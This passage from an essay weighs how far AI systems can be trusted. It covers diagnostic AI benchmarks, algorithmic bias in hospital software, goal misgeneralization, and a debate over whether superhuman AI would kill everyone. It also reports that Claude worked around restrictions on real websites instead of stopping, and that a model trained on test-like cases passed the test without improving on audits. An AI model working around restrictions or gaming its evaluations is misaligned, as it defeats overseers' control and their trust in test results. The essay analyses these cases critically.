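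MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the favourite. The other two object to wasteful tests and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the same model treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and misdiagnosed the patient at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, confirmed the answer with a test for toxic alcohols, and spent $795.

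EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results in the published version. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the doctors scored 47 per cent.

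If MAI-DxO has no judgement, that did not make it less accurate than these doctors. The system also had to work out which information it needed, so its task was closer than a multiple-choice exam to the ill-defined problems that Jaeger thinks algorithms cannot handle. But it was given the goal of finding a diagnosis, and the answers it received came from files written by people who had already examined the patient, so it did not have to notice that someone was limping or seemed frightened.

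The comparison also favours the machine in some ways. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were generalists, who would normally send patients like these to a specialist, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. All the patients in the journal cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

A system that does well on a test where every patient is ill could still raise many false alarms in ordinary practice. Suppose a system detects every brain tumour but also wrongly reports a tumour in 5 per cent of patients who don't have one. It would score 100 per cent on a test where every patient has a tumour. But if 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and ten of them have a tumour, it will raise about 60 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

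Other researchers have used real cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April study, also in *Science*, that included past emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, although it too relied on information that people had collected. Neither study shows whether using AI would help more patients recover. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, and KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says the researchers will start with sorting patients in the emergency waiting room by urgency.

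Even a perfect diagnosis does not settle what to do next. An 88-year-old with a slow-growing cancer may prefer living with it to spending months recovering from an operation. Weizenbaum's distinction is useful here, but it does not favour doctors over machines, because the choice belongs to the patient. Skill at diagnosis gives neither a doctor nor a program the right to make it.

### Who answers for the decision

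Hospitals could use MAI-DxO as Jaeger recommends, as a tool that advises a doctor who remains responsible. The doctor would then have to decide which diagnosis to follow when the two disagreed. If the published percentages held for one doctor and the program on the same 100 cases, the program would be right and the doctor wrong in at least 47 of them. The doctor would be right and the program wrong in at most 17, because the program makes only 17 mistakes. Doctors who always followed their own diagnosis in these disagreements would therefore harm many more patients than they helped. If they always accepted the program's diagnosis instead, they would be responsible for decisions they had not made.

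A doctor could do better with a way to tell which 17 diagnoses are wrong, and knowing how the program reached them would help. Weizenbaum thought that even huge computer systems could be understood if they were models of robust theories. For example, an engineer who understands the theory of bridges can follow a program that calculates the load on one. But a trained system need not be based on any theory of its subject, and nobody wrote the rule it uses to get from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

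The same difficulty arises when someone wants to contest a decision. The nursing college could tell its rejected applicant that two more months of paid care work would have earned her a place. If it replaced its formula with a trained network that read whole applications, it could still alter details in her file, rerun the network and see whether the decision changed. This would show her what to improve, but nobody could defend the weight given to care work, because nobody chose it.

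People choose what a system learns to predict, what data it learns from and where others may use it, and they can answer for those choices. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had designed it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as less in need.

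Someone chose to have the program predict cost, and that choice biased it against Black patients even though nobody wrote a rule about race and race was not an input. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Responsibility for a trained system's mistakes therefore need not disappear, as Weizenbaum feared it would, but finding it requires examining the design of the training as well as the program's instructions.

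### Goals that nobody chose

A trained system can go wrong even when its makers reward exactly what they want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from the rewards which of the two the program had learned.

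Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, argue that evolution had a similar result on a much larger scale. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Before contraception, an early human who wanted as many descendants as possible would have had about as many children as one who wanted sex and loved whatever children arrived, so selection could not reliably favour the first. Once contraception existed, the two would behave very differently from each other.

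Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Engineers reward a system for behaving well in training, and it acquires drives that happen to produce good behaviour there. When the system gains the power to do new things, as people did when they invented contraception, it may act on those drives in ways its makers would hate. They conclude that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

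The AI researcher Quintin Pope had rejected an earlier version of this comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that evolution shapes a person's goals only indirectly. It shapes genes, the genes build a brain that finds certain things rewarding, and the brain then learns what to want during its lifetime. Training a network is more like that lifetime of learning than like evolution, because it directly adjusts the connections that produce the behaviour. And people usually come to value the things that rewarded them.

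Pope also denied that modern people are like a system that finished its training in one environment and then had to act in another, because people who love ice cream learned to love it by eating it. He thought the lesson for engineers is simply not to reward behaviour they don't want.

Pope's objection considerably weakens the comparison as a forecast. Evolution could change genes only once per generation and could not inspect a brain, while engineers can examine a system's behaviour every day and retrain it. Early humans could not have aimed to spread their genes because they did not know what genes were, whereas a language model learns about honesty from many books. But the coin game shows that Pope's lesson is incomplete, because the program learned to run past a coin even though the researchers never rewarded it for doing so.

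The problem also shrank when even a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place. So unintended goals are not inevitable, but engineers have to think of the situations in which the goal they want and similar goals would lead to different behaviour. This was easy with a coin but is much harder with honesty or obedience, especially if the difference appears only when the system has a chance to do serious damage.

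### Shaping a trained system

The best evidence on how well engineers can do this comes from companies that train language models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a very different task from acting. Training on documents that explain how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

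They also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. It scored better on the test but did no better on separate audits. One would expect this if the model had learned how to handle that kind of case rather than a general reluctance to misbehave. The result is a warning to anyone who would approve a system because it passes a particular test, especially if its makers have seen the test.

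The experiments count against the idea that good behaviour can never carry over to new situations. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can emulate morality in software, if emulating it means getting a program to act well. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that good conduct on a test is far from the whole of morality. Good behaviour has also not carried over reliably so far. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, meant to give a model the intended goals and character, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

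Anthropic has also seen failures outside planned experiments. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

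Training may have rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than respecting limits, though the incidents alone do not establish this. They are also far less severe than the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But they do show that companies cannot yet count on the models they train to stay within intended limits.

### Acting on an uncertain answer

The belief that machines are incapable can make people too cautious or not cautious enough. A hospital that refused to consult a diagnostic program because it "only calculates" could miss diseases that the program would have found. But someone who is sure that a program cannot pursue a goal of its own has no reason to check whether it will work around a restriction, and may give it access to a bank account or a hospital's records after testing only its accuracy. The effect on the owner of the website is the same whether or not Claude "really"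 had a goal when it got past those restrictions.

People who think machines are capable can make the opposite mistakes. They may give a system work it does badly because it did something else brilliantly, or hold back a simple, useful program for fear of what a much more powerful one might do. The table shows what each view implies for decisions, including what goes wrong if people act on a view that is false.

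| View | What people may delegate | Who answers for errors | How to test the system | The mistake if the view is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot have general intelligence (Landgrebe and Smith, Jaeger) | Narrow, well-defined tasks, with people reviewing the results | The people who build and use the tool | Measure how reliably it does that one task | Refusing good help, or giving a system wide access without checking what it will do with it |
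| People can write knowledge and reasoning as rules | Decisions whose rules people can state and defend | Whoever adopted the rule | Read the rules and try them on unusual cases | Forcing people's lives into rules that do not fit them |
| Training or artificial evolution can find an intelligent design | Potentially any task, as far as tests justify it | Whoever chose the training target, the data and the use | Try situations unlike the training, look for unintended goals, and widen access slowly | Relying on a system for work that it will never do well |
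| Some choices belong to people, however capable machines become (Weizenbaum) | Calculation and advice, but not the choice itself | The person who makes the choice | Check that this person can understand the advice and reject it | Accepting worse decisions for the sake of a human decision-maker |
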